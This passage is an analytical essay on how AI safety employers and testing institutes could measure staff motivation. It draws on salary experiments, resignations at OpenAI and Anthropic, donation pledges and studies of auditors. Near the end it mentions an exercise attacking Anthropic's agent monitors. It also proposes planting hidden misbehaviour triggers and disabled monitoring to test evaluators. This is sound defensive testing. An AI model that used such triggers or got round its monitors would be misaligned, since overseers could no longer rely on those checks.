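The motives of the ablest applicants matter to an employer as well as the average. The Zambian panels hired from the top of the pool, where applicants were equally prosocial in both groups. The institute should therefore also compare motives among the fifth of applicants who did best on the work test. Each group would have about 79 of them, enough to detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations but not one of 0.2. The institute should also count the applicants at each salary who are both able and strongly motivated, since their number can rise even while average motivation falls.

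The German semiconductor company usually received about 12 applications per vacancy, so it would need 66 vacancies to reach 786 applicants. With 80 applicants per vacancy, ten vacancies would be enough. A small testing organisation would have to combine similar vacancies over a year or more, or share the experiment with other employers. If each employer advertised its own job at two salaries, a researcher could compare applicants within each employer and average the differences.

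A large AI company might reach the number with a single popular post, but the result would apply only to people willing to work for that company. MATS, the research training programme, attracted about 2,200 applicants for one summer. If it advertised two levels of financial support and everyone answered the questionnaire, it could detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. But its applicants want training and many are early in their careers, so they may respond to money differently from an experienced engineer with a mortgage.

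Public employers have less freedom to vary pay because they often have to follow pay scales. The UK AI Security Institute could still vary how it advertises the same pay package. One version of an advert might start with the full salary, including the technical allowance, and the other might start with the institute's influence on governments and give the salary further down. Like the tutoring experiment, this would test the effect of drawing attention to pay, not of paying more.

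An employer that does advertise two salaries should pay everyone it hires the higher one. If it hired ten people, five from each group, this would cost $550,000 a year more than paying each person the salary advertised to them. With unequal pay, colleagues could discover that chance had set their salaries, and disappointment about money could distort later comparisons of their work. The employer could probably run this experiment only once, because engineers who heard about it would stop believing the lower figure.

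## What people do when money is at stake

People sometimes turn down a fortune or resign shortly before they would have received one. These are real decisions involving far more money than a researcher could offer in an experiment. But each person decides under different circumstances, and newspapers write about those who leave and rarely about the colleagues who stay. Drawing conclusions about motives requires knowing how much each person gave up and how many people made the opposite choice.

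### How to read a costly choice

Judging a person's motives from a choice about money requires knowing what she gave up, what she kept, what else she gained, and how many others faced the same choice and acted differently. AI companies pay largely in shares, so what she gave up and what she kept usually depend on vesting, in which shares become an employee's own after she has worked for a set time.

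In an invented example, a company grants Hana $4 million in shares over four years, and the first eighth vests after six months. She leaves for a testing institute after four months, losing the $500,000 she would have received by staying two more. A newspaper might report that she gave up $4 million, but she would have had to work another 44 months to get all of it.

Hana also kept $2 million in shares from an earlier employer, so she could afford to lose $500,000 more easily than a colleague with debts. She gained some admiring press coverage and a job she finds more interesting. If 50 people joined the company when she did and 20 of them left early for similar reasons, concern about harm may be common there. If she was the only one who left for those reasons, her decision is little evidence of what the other 49 think.

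A costly choice also depends on what a person believes. Someone who cares deeply about harm from AI will stay if she thinks her employer reduces it, and may leave if she changes her mind.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI safety at OpenAI as a governance researcher from 2022 to 2024. When he left, OpenAI would let him keep his vested shares only if he promised not to disparage the company, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blog's account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies. He refused to sign, although he said at the time that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, and he kept the shares.

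He lost nothing in the end, but his motives have to be judged by what he expected when he refused. Someone who thinks she has an 80% chance of losing $1 million accepts an expected loss of $800,000, even if she ends up keeping the money. For a family with little other wealth, the risk is worse than that figure suggests.

Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. He used his freedom to warn about the dangers of AI, which fits mission motivation well. It also helped him become a well-known critic, though few people would risk so much money for the chance of that. To find out how unusual he was, a researcher would have to count the colleagues who left on the same terms and signed. Some of them may have cared just as much but had nothing they wanted to say in public, or wanted the money to pay for their own safety research.

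### Meta's offers in 2025

In 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026, Axios) reports that competition for the most sought-after people pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that summer that many of his staff had turned Meta down and that some would not even talk to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei had an obvious interest in saying so, and he did not say how many people had received offers.

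Even a true count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because people who stayed at Anthropic kept shares that were rising in value. Suppose an engineer had $5 million in unvested Anthropic shares in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, and Meta offered her $20 million to leave. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026 valued at $1.3 trillion, 21 times as much, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Even if dilution from new shares had halved the value of her stake, she would have about $50 million, so refusing Meta would have made her richer. She could not have known this in 2025, so a researcher would need to ask what she then expected her shares to be worth.

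A refusal may also be temporary. In August 2025, the press reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had rejected a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description. He left for Meta that autumn, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*. Anyone studying his motives in August would have recorded that he put his company ahead of the money. He also had a founder's stake in a start-up that investors valued at $12 billion, so refusing may have cost him much less than the reported figure.

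Meta mainly wanted people who could make its models more capable. Those who refused its offers may have been loyal to their employer or confident in its shares, but their refusals are little evidence of safety researchers' motives. Refusals by members of safety teams would be better evidence, particularly if Meta had offered them equally interesting safety work.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon had been there for four months and that staff have to stay for six before their shares vest. He therefore left two months before he would have received any shares. Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years in their jobs, presumably with vested shares.

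Like Hana, Coxon gave up the shares he would have received after two more months, plus whatever he would have earned by staying longer. He kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked since 2023. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* notes that he has not disclosed how many he holds. At Stanford University in November, he agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said he liked money. He also said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, The Standard reports.

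His resignation post had over 115 million views within two days. Leaving before his shares vested also made his warning more credible, as he pointed out, because he no longer benefited from a higher valuation of Anthropic. A person who wanted fame could have made the same choice, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a man with hardly any online presence who said the response surprised him. If he didn't expect the attention, it can't have been his reason for leaving.

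Coxon worked on capabilities, specialising in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and he wasn't known for being vocal about safety. While he was at OpenAI, a friend urged him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he didn't. He said he had expected governments to slow AI development if necessary. According to 不懂经, a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the following year changed his mind. Some of those present no longer expected regulation in time, and thought international cooperation even less likely.

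Coxon's resignation is evidence that a capabilities researcher can care enough about harm to give up money. It is not evidence that safety jobs attract such people, and if anything it weakens that case, because it suggests that some people with strong mission motivation work on capabilities. Coxon had worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, well before he resigned, so his resignation also shows how a change of belief can make someone act on a concern he has had for years.

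Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, shares much of Coxon's fear but has stayed at the company. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and he has said that Anthropic has no plan that would solve alignment for superintelligence, as Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports. His staying doesn't necessarily mean he cares less than Coxon, because their jobs were different. Someone who wanted only to reduce harm might resign from Coxon's job, which was to make the company's models more powerful, but stay in Hubinger's, which is to make them safe.

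Joe Benton's departure is more direct evidence about safety staff. He left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026 and later wrote that humanity may not survive the race to build machines much smarter than people. METR pays lower salaries than the big companies, so he may well have taken a pay cut. Calculating the size of any cut would require knowing his old and new salaries and what shares he lost or kept.

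### Resignations with no known price

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig resigned as a researcher at OpenAI. Both publicly explained why. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward the company for making users more dependent on it. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values guided what it did. Scripps News reports these reasons but not what either gave up financially.

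A resignation shows little more than a questionnaire would unless we know how much money the person gave up. A researcher with $5 million in vested shares and only $100,000 left to vest gives up little by resigning on principle, while one with nothing vested could lose everything she had hoped to earn. Their resignation letters might be equally sincere, but only the second researcher has shown that she would give up a large part of her expected wealth.

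People also leave for more than one reason. Sharma planned to write and study poetry, so he may have wanted a different life as well as a clear conscience. To separate these motives, a researcher could ask leavers whether they would have stayed if the company had fixed the problem they complained about. She should also ask how much the shares they kept and lost were worth, and what their next salary was. Many leavers would probably answer only if she promised to publish only averages.

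### How many people stay in safety work

These cases are memorable because they are unusual, so they can't show what most people do. Surveys of former MATS fellows give a broader picture of where people go after training for AI safety research. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

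But only 46% of alumni replied, and people who had left the field had less reason to answer. Of those who replied, 78% work in alignment, which is about 36% of all alumni. The true share is therefore between 36%, if none of those who didn't reply work in alignment, and 90%, if all of them do. If they were half as likely to work in alignment as those who replied, it would be 57%.

The same calculation for capabilities work gives a range from under 1% to about 55%. MATS later explained that two more eligible alumni who chose "capabilities" had answered too late to be included. Counting them would triple the share among respondents to 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading because it would still leave out other people who had answered late. Some staff on company safety teams ticked both alignment and capabilities, so the categories overlap.

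Public information can narrow the range without more survey responses. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, 85 of whom did not answer. Suppose a researcher looked up the current jobs of 60 of those 85 and found that 36 worked in alignment. Adding the 56 respondents in alignment makes 92 people, or 59% of all alumni. If the remaining 25 all worked in alignment too, the share would be 75%, so the range would shrink from 54 percentage points to 16. MATS said it was looking up its alumni's jobs this way.

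In a later call for applications, MATS, which had by then trained 446 people, says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. The 80% figure may be right, but it comes from an advertisement, and MATS doesn't explain there how it got the number. "Safety or security" is also broader than the alignment work in the earlier survey, so the two percentages don't show whether alumni have become more or less likely to stay in the field.

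A 2025 survey is more detailed but less reliable. Its 123 replies came mostly from alumni still engaged with the programme. The table in MATS's analysis puts between 83% and 100% of each intake at AI safety organisations, but the summary below it gives 50–80% or more. The table also puts between 50% and 100% of each intake at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Across all nine intakes, about 95% of people are at safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. At least 76% must therefore be in both groups, possibly because the analysis counts companies such as Anthropic as safety organisations. Because of this overlap, the table can't show how many people chose a charity or a public institute over a better-paid company.

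None of these surveys measures a sacrifice. Alumni may work in alignment because they care about it, because they like it, or because no capabilities team has offered them a job. In the 2024 survey, one person who was about to join Anthropic hoped to contribute to useful alignment work and to build up "career capital, savings, etc." The survey counts this person only as someone working on alignment. In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without any stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. This is closer to a measure of motive, but they answered after the programme, when they already had the money and knew how useful the training had been. Even a selfish person might work unpaid for a few months to get a much better job.

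Turnover on safety teams would be a more direct test. In August 2024, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in Fortune that the number of people there working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate doesn't show why they left. If most of them joined other safety teams, as Benton did when he moved to METR, OpenAI lost them but the field did not. If most took better-paid capabilities jobs, pay or interest probably mattered more to them than the mission. A researcher would also need to know how many people left OpenAI's other teams in the same period, since many employees might have been leaving for reasons unrelated to safety.

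### Promising the money away in advance

People can find out how much pay is influencing them by promising, before they choose a job, to give it away. Jay Bailey did this while considering whether to join the safety team of a frontier AI company. He thought that money had less influence on him than on most people, but realised that most applicants probably think the same. So he told several people close to him that if he took such a job, he would donate everything it paid above what he would have earned in a lower-paid job elsewhere.

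He was applying to a frontier company at the time and had no offer yet. Almost at once, he felt much less interested in the job. He already had enough money and lived well below his means, and he had not noticed until then that pay was affecting him. His experience supports the view that people can misjudge their own motives, although it is one man's report of a feeling.

Suppose an applicant could earn $200,000 at a charity and $350,000 at a company. Under a pledge like Bailey's, she would donate $150,000 a year if she joined the company, so both jobs would leave her with roughly the same income. If she still wanted the company job, she would have another reason, such as influence, interesting work or a famous name on her CV. The pledge removes only the pay difference, so it can't show which of these reasons she has. She should also set the $200,000 baseline in advance, because otherwise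 she could later persuade herself that she would have earned $300,000 elsewhere and donate less.

A researcher could turn this into an experiment by asking applicants to rate their interest in both jobs from 0 to 10, with a random half first imagining that they had made the pledge. If the company job averaged 8 without the pledge and 5 with it, while the charity job averaged 6 in both groups, the extra pay would account for three points of interest in the company job. Because the pledge would be imaginary, some people would underestimate its effect, as Bailey would have before he made his.

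A pledge is better evidence if it is hard to break. Bailey gave people permission to ask him publicly whether he was keeping his, which would make breaking it embarrassing but not impossible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has promised 80% of his shares to charity, but the pledge is revocable (Lake, 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*). All seven co-founders have made the same promise, worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price. A historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* says that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

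The percentage pledged is also a poor measure of sacrifice. Lake puts Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion. If all of it is in shares, he would still have about $4.7 billion after giving away 80%. An engineer who gives up $50,000 of her $200,000 salary pledges a much smaller share, but she is more likely to notice a difference in how she lives.

The timing of a promise also matters. Bailey made his before he had an offer, when it could still affect which job he took. Coxon promised his OpenAI shares after he had left both companies and the public had criticised him for keeping them. His donation could do a great deal of good, but the promise can't show why he took either job or why he left. He may also have made it to repair his reputation.

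Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, a researcher could compare what safety and capabilities staff give away, adjusting for how much each person owns. As in the charity tasks, she should count gifts to AI safety separately from other gifts.

### Two reasons to stay

Most safety researchers at AI companies have not resigned, perhaps because they can do more good inside. Curi reports that researchers say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation and work with state lawmakers. The company later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. It is hard to say how much the researchers achieved, because OpenAI says its policy depends on what it sees in its own technology,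 and executives were also responding to a wider political backlash.

Kokotajlo remembers having less influence. He told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, but then did practically nothing. OpenAI was also still willing to dismiss staff, firing three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Pay and standing could explain just as well why researchers stay. A researcher who leaves loses her salary, unvested shares, colleagues, access to new models and place near important decisions. After Kokotajlo left, one researcher told him that he was now nobody and asked who would protect him. Coxon suggested that staying can also be a way to cope with fear, because watching the next model being trained gives people a feeling of control.

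Both explanations can be true of the same person. A researcher with valuable vested shares might stay for the mission and also have more influence because of her wealth. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. But a threat to leave works only if the company believes it, and the company is more likely to believe someone who can afford to go.

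Coxon also described Anthropic staff who readily moved to work that was less prestigious and less interesting to them when the company's mission required it. Accepting such work is better evidence of mission motivation than staying in a comfortable job. But these staff kept their salaries and shares, and the mission they served included keeping Anthropic ahead of its rivals.

One way to separate the two explanations is to count resignations just before and just after employees' first shares vest. People who care mostly about money will wait for the shares, while some of those who leave over the mission will not. Suppose that across several companies, 12 safety researchers resign within two months of their first vesting date, three before it and nine after. Over the same period, 20 capabilities staff resign before their date and 140 after. A quarter of the departing safety researchers left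 before their shares vested, compared with an eighth of the departing capabilities staff. With only 12 safety resignations, though, a share that high would occur by chance about one time in five even if both groups behaved the same way.

An employee who says she stays for her influence could record in advance what would make her leave. She might tell an outside researcher that she will resign if her company releases a model against her team's advice twice in a year. If that happens and she stays, she may have a good new reason, but she will have to explain it to the researcher.

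## Whether motives change the quality of safety work

An employer that hires people who care about harm from AI still needs to know whether they do better work. Such people might try harder when nobody can check, choose important problems over ones that are easy to publish, report bad news more readily, or stay long enough to become good at the job. No known study tests any of this on AI safety staff, so the evidence comes from studies of health workers, social workers and pollution auditors.

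### Effort that nobody checks

Community health workers in Pakistan are supposed to visit every household in their area each month, but their managers don't monitor the visits. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, ran an experiment with such workers in 710 communities. Some attended three monthly sessions, where they watched the district's health chief describe the organisation's mission and then discussed it. Others could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their salary for visiting more households. Some received both, and a control group received neither. Each month, surveyors asked ten randomly chosen households in each community whether a worker had come and what she had done.

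| What workers received | Households visited in a month | Other tasks, such as checks on pregnant women and children |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.3% | baseline |
| Mission sessions | 41.0% | better by 0.125 standard deviations |
| Bonus | 45.0% | no clear change |
| Both | 42.4% | better by 0.135 standard deviations |

The bonus produced more visits than the mission sessions did, but only the mission sessions improved performance on tasks that earned no bonus. Another group took a refresher course on the same health topics without discussing the mission and did not clearly improve, so new knowledge doesn't explain the result. *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2025), the version published two years later, also reports better health among children in the communities these workers served.

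The workers in Khan's experiment already had their jobs, so it shows that strengthening mission motivation can improve work, but not that hiring people who already have that motivation would bring the same improvement. People with other motives can also work hard, as the Zambian health workers recruited with a career poster did.

### Important problems and publishable ones

Publication may affect safety researchers much as the bonus affected the health workers, because it rewards one visible part of the job. Suppose a researcher could spend six months either writing a paper about a strange new model behaviour or testing whether a dull monitoring system misses attacks. The paper would help her career more, but if she mainly wants less harm from AI, she has a reason to test the monitoring system. Khan's results make this plausible, but nobody has compared the problems that safety researchers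 with different motives choose.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why someone may have to act against their own interest to produce good tests of AI models. Whoever builds a better test receives only a fraction of its value to the public, and so invests too little in it. For example, a test might cost $300,000 to build and be worth $1 million to the public, of which its builder can collect 20%. A builder who cares only about money won't start, because they would lose $100,000, but one who cares about the public benefit might accept the loss. The paper also argues that writing questions that still challenge the best models takes rare expert judgement, which concern about AI can't replace.

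### Staying in the job

Committed people may also do better work because they stay and gain experience. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a working paper by the economist Canice Prendergast, cites several studies in which social workers who reported more commitment to their clients were less likely to leave. These are correlations, and good working conditions could increase both commitment and how long people stay.

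In AI safety, commitment could also make people leave. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that senior safety staff left several AI companies over about a year, and that some had hinted at disagreements about how fast their employers released models. Suppose managers ignore the reports of a 20-person safety team that has ten strongly committed members. If five of those ten resign but only two of the others do, the committed share of the team falls from 50% to 38%.

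### Why some officials should be biased

*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) argues that the best official for a job is often biased, because bias affects how hard she works to reach the right decision. In some jobs she should favour the people she deals with more than her employer does, and in others she should be more hostile to them.

A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him will diagnose him carefully. A tax cheat is better off with a careless inspector, so an inspector who dislikes cheats has more reason to check his accounts than one who sympathises with him. Complaints strengthen the case for hostile officials, because people tend to benefit from carelessness when they can get harmful mistakes corrected and keep the helpful ones. Customers, for example, point out when they receive too little change but often keep quiet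 when they receive too much.

For an AI evaluator, the developer is in the customer's position. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a pass is worth $10 million more to the developer than a fail, whether or not the model is safe. The developer gets 60% of wrong fails overturned, but outsiders catch only 10% of wrong passes. If the evaluator becomes 20 percentage points more accurate with both safe and dangerous models, the developer gains 0.2 × 10 × 0.4 = $0.8 million per safe model and loses 0.2 × 10 × 0.9 = $1.8 million per dangerous one, an average loss of $0.5 million per model. An evaluator who wants the developer to do well therefore has a reason to look less closely.

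The result changes if the developer pays for the harm. If releasing a dangerous model cost the developer $15 million in damages and lost customers, it would be $5 million worse off if the evaluator wrongly passed the model than if the evaluator failed it. More accurate evaluation would then benefit the developer by about $0.85 million per model, and a friendly evaluator would have a reason to be thorough. So strict liability for developers would weaken the case for hostile evaluators.

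Prendergast's model assumes that officials have to hand over whatever they find, so bias affects only their effort. An AI evaluator also decides how to describe an ambiguous result, and a hostile one may describe it unfairly.

Employers can't rely on applicants to have the right bias. Prendergast finds that when people's views differ enough, a job attracts both the officials an employer most wants and those it least wants, because both value the power to decide cases. People with moderate views stay away. A welfare office that needs strict officers may also attract people who want to approve everyone and will risk dismissal to do it. An institute that tests AI models might similarly attract both people who expect catastrophe and people who want to get models released quickly. The institute should look at the spread of applicants' scores as well as the average, because if half scored 2 on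 a seven-point scale of concern about AI and half scored 6, the average would be a moderate 4.

The evidence for these ideas is mostly descriptive. Prendergast's working paper cites a 1964 survey in which 83% of social workers considered service to clients important and only 9% mentioned taxpayers or the general public. Studies describe police officers as suspicious of the people they deal with. These attitudes suit the two jobs, but people may have acquired them through the work.

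### How two evaluators would err

Suppose two evaluators, Ines and Jonas, each test 100 AI systems with a dangerous flaw and 100 sound ones. Ines expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and Jonas hopes the systems' developer will hire him. Their tests give each system a suspicion score, which averages 2 for flawed systems and 0 for sound ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Ines flags a system as dangerous at a lower score than a neutral evaluator would, and Jonas at a higher one.

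| Evaluator | Raises the alarm above | Flawed systems missed | Sound systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.0 | 16 | 16 |
| Ines | 0.5 | 7 | 31 |
| Jonas | 1.5 | 31 | 7 |

Ines, Jonas and the neutral evaluator are equally good at telling flawed systems from sound ones (an AUC of 0.92), and Ines and Jonas make the same number of mistakes. If a missed flaw does five times as much harm as a false alarm, Ines's mistakes do 66 units of harm, the neutral evaluator's 96 and Jonas's 162. The developer will also dispute Ines's false alarms, while the flaws Jonas misses may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. But if Ines raises too many false alarms, people may start to ignore her warnings about real flaws too.

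Their motives could also affect when they stop looking for flaws. Ines may stop once she finds something alarming, and Jonas may stop once the results look clean. Jonas may instead search harder than anyone to impress his future employer, then describe the worst flaw privately and tone it down in the published report. His ambition would make him work harder but report less honestly, so an employer should measure effort and honesty separately.

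### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant normally chooses and pays. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, they assigned these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

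Under the ordinary system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper measurements usually cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot, but engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 44% of readings should have failed, and auditors passed roughly two-thirds of those, or 29% of all readings.

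The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Plants responded by polluting less, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to pass under the new system. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain this difference. It is the best evidence that incentives can matter more than the choice of person, because a regulator judging these firms' honesty would have rated them differently depending on who was paying them. However, the evidence is about firms rather than individuals, and a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful people to the plants where engineers might check their work.

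Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment also didn't measure the auditors' motives, so it can't show whether auditors who cared about clean air had resisted the old incentives.

In Pakistan, too, a small bonus improved the one task it rewarded more than the mission sessions did. So when an employer can recheck the work, changing the incentives is probably the surer way to improve it. Mission motivation can add more when nobody knows in advance what to check, for example when an evaluator has to think of a danger that no existing test covers.

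### Evaluators' shares and next jobs

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many outside evaluators are small organisations that rely on developers' money, and some may hold shares in a developer or receive bonuses linked to its financial results. Even an evaluator who takes no money from developers needs access to their models. Developers decide who gets access, and researchers who probe a model risk losing it, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

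Recent rules require independent evaluators but give less detail on how to secure that independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. The EU's 2025 code of practice requires signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The 2026 Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit. Neither quoted passage covers whether an evaluator may own shares in the developer or later take a job there. Under the Illinois wording, developers also hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

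Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on terms for outside evaluators' independence before the evaluators start work inside a company. The paper also mentions cooling-off periods, which restrict where people can work after an assessment, but as a way to protect trade secrets rather than independence.

A cooling-off period could also protect honesty. If evaluators had to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed, Jonas would have less to gain from pleasing it, and people who saw the job mainly as a route into that company might not apply. Some good candidates would also stay away. Banning everyone who had ever worked for a developer from evaluator jobs would do much more harm, because the field is small and former employees know best where a company's problems are likely to be.

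A developer can also get a good report by withholding information. To prevent this, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. It also recommends disclosing financial conflicts of interest and recusing the people who have them. It describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain.

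### A field that shares its beliefs

Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism groups, a few online forums and training programmes such as MATS. Critics worry that people with similar backgrounds will overlook the same dangers. The field may also overlook dangers because of where its evaluators live. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research finding that people from poorer regions of the world are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

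Shared beliefs can make additional evaluators almost useless. Suppose three evaluators each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, about 3% of flaws will get past all three. Now suppose that 20% of flaws are of a kind that none of them thinks to look for, and that each misses 12.5% of the rest independently. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 20% of flaws now get past all three, and a fourth evaluator from the same community would barely reduce that.

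A shared belief can also take the form of trust in a company, which can make an evaluator lenient and would not appear in a register of shareholdings. Around 2024, a critic on the effective altruism forum complained that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, was sending worried people to OpenAI and Anthropic without enough warning about how the companies behaved. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that a job at such a company, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers.

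Defenders reply to the critics that much of this work exists because people who were worried about AI did it and paid for it when few others would. They add that a hospital does not look for doctors who are neutral about disease. This is a good argument for recruiting people who want to reduce harm, but not for requiring them to agree about where the harm will come from. A team can select for wanting to reduce harm and still recruit a fraud investigator, a specialist in discrimination and someone who thinks that talk of extinction is exaggerated. It could then test whether these recruits find flaws that their colleagues miss.

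### Planting flaws and counting what people find

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These findings were useful, but we can't judge from them how good the evaluator was, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities existed.

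An employer can solve this problem by planting flaws. The economist David Rahman made a similar proposal in 2012, in which the employer secretly changes what an inspector is monitoring, at random, and checks whether the inspector reports the change. For AI evaluators, a separate team might hide an instruction that makes a model misbehave, switch off part of a monitoring system or alter a few test results. The team should also include sound systems, because an evaluator who flags everything will find every flaw. If evaluators also rate their suspicion of each system from 0 to 100, the employer can calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures skill separately from readiness to raise the alarm.

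Suppose evaluators with strong mission motivation find 14 of 20 planted flaws, and other evaluators find 10 of 20 different but equally difficult flaws. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 15 points. The 95% interval runs from about −10 to +50 points. If both groups had a true detection rate of 60%, a gap of four or more flaws would occur by chance about one time in four.

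For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50%, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90 flaws.

If the groups then found 63 and 45 of their 90, the interval would run from 6 to 34 points.

Giving both groups the same flaws to find is more efficient, because some flaws are easy for everyone and others are too hard for anyone. Suppose that, of 20 flaws, both groups found nine, only the first found five, only the second found one, and neither found the remaining five. Only the six flaws that one group found and the other missed help distinguish the groups. A split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur by chance about one time in five, but if this pattern continued, about 56 flaws would be enough to tell the groups apart.

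These calculations test only whether these particular evaluators differ. If one brilliant person found most of the first group's flaws, the result would be weak evidence about mission motivation. Suppose each evaluator examines ten different flaws, and a tenth of the variation in success comes from differences between evaluators. The correction used for similar applicants from the same university then raises the number of flaws needed per group from 90 to about 170. The study would need about 17 evaluators in each group, or 34 in total, which is more than METR's entire staff of 30.

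### Reviewing real work

Planted flaws may differ from real ones, so an employer should also have a second team repeat a random sample of real assessments. The second team should not know what the first concluded or who did the work. If the teams disagree on 15% of pass-or-fail verdicts, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 7.5%. It could be much higher if both teams make the same mistakes, because those won't show up as disagreements.

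Outsiders can also replicate a developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says third-party assessments can confirm a developer's evaluations and add independent methods. Replication is a fair test of an evaluator only if both sides have similar access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, they could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A weak report produced under those conditions would be little evidence of the evaluators' skill and even less of their motives.

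An institute should also record every verdict and what happened afterwards. If ten models turned out to have a dangerous flaw and the institute had passed four of them, its miss rate is 40%. False alarms are harder to count, because a developer may never release a model that failed, so nobody learns whether it was safe. A second team could examine some of these models more thoroughly, without knowing the verdicts. It should also examine some that passed, because waiting for incidents would miss dangerous flaws that had not yet caused harm.

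## Combining the measures in one hiring round

An employer can use most of these methods in a single hiring round, but it should judge individual applicants on only a few of them. Suppose a testing institute wants to hire six evaluators at $260,000 a year, and 200 people apply. The next table gives a possible plan, with invented costs that assume staff time at $150 an hour.

| Step | What happens | Cost | Who sees individual results | What the results are for |
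|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The institute runs two versions of the advert | $3,000 | an outside university | comparing groups only |
| After applying | The university surveys applicants and asks them to divide money with charities | $14,800 | the university | comparing groups only |
| Sifting | Staff read 200 short applications | $5,000 | the readers | choosing 60 people for the work test |
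| Work test | 60 people examine a model for three paid hours | $27,000 | markers who don't know the names | choosing 20 people to interview |
| Interview | Two interviewers ask everyone the same questions | $9,000 | the interviewers | choosing ten finalists |
| Final checks | Staff call referees and collect financial disclosures | $3,000 | the interviewers see references, a compliance officer sees finances | choosing six people and removing conflicts of interest |
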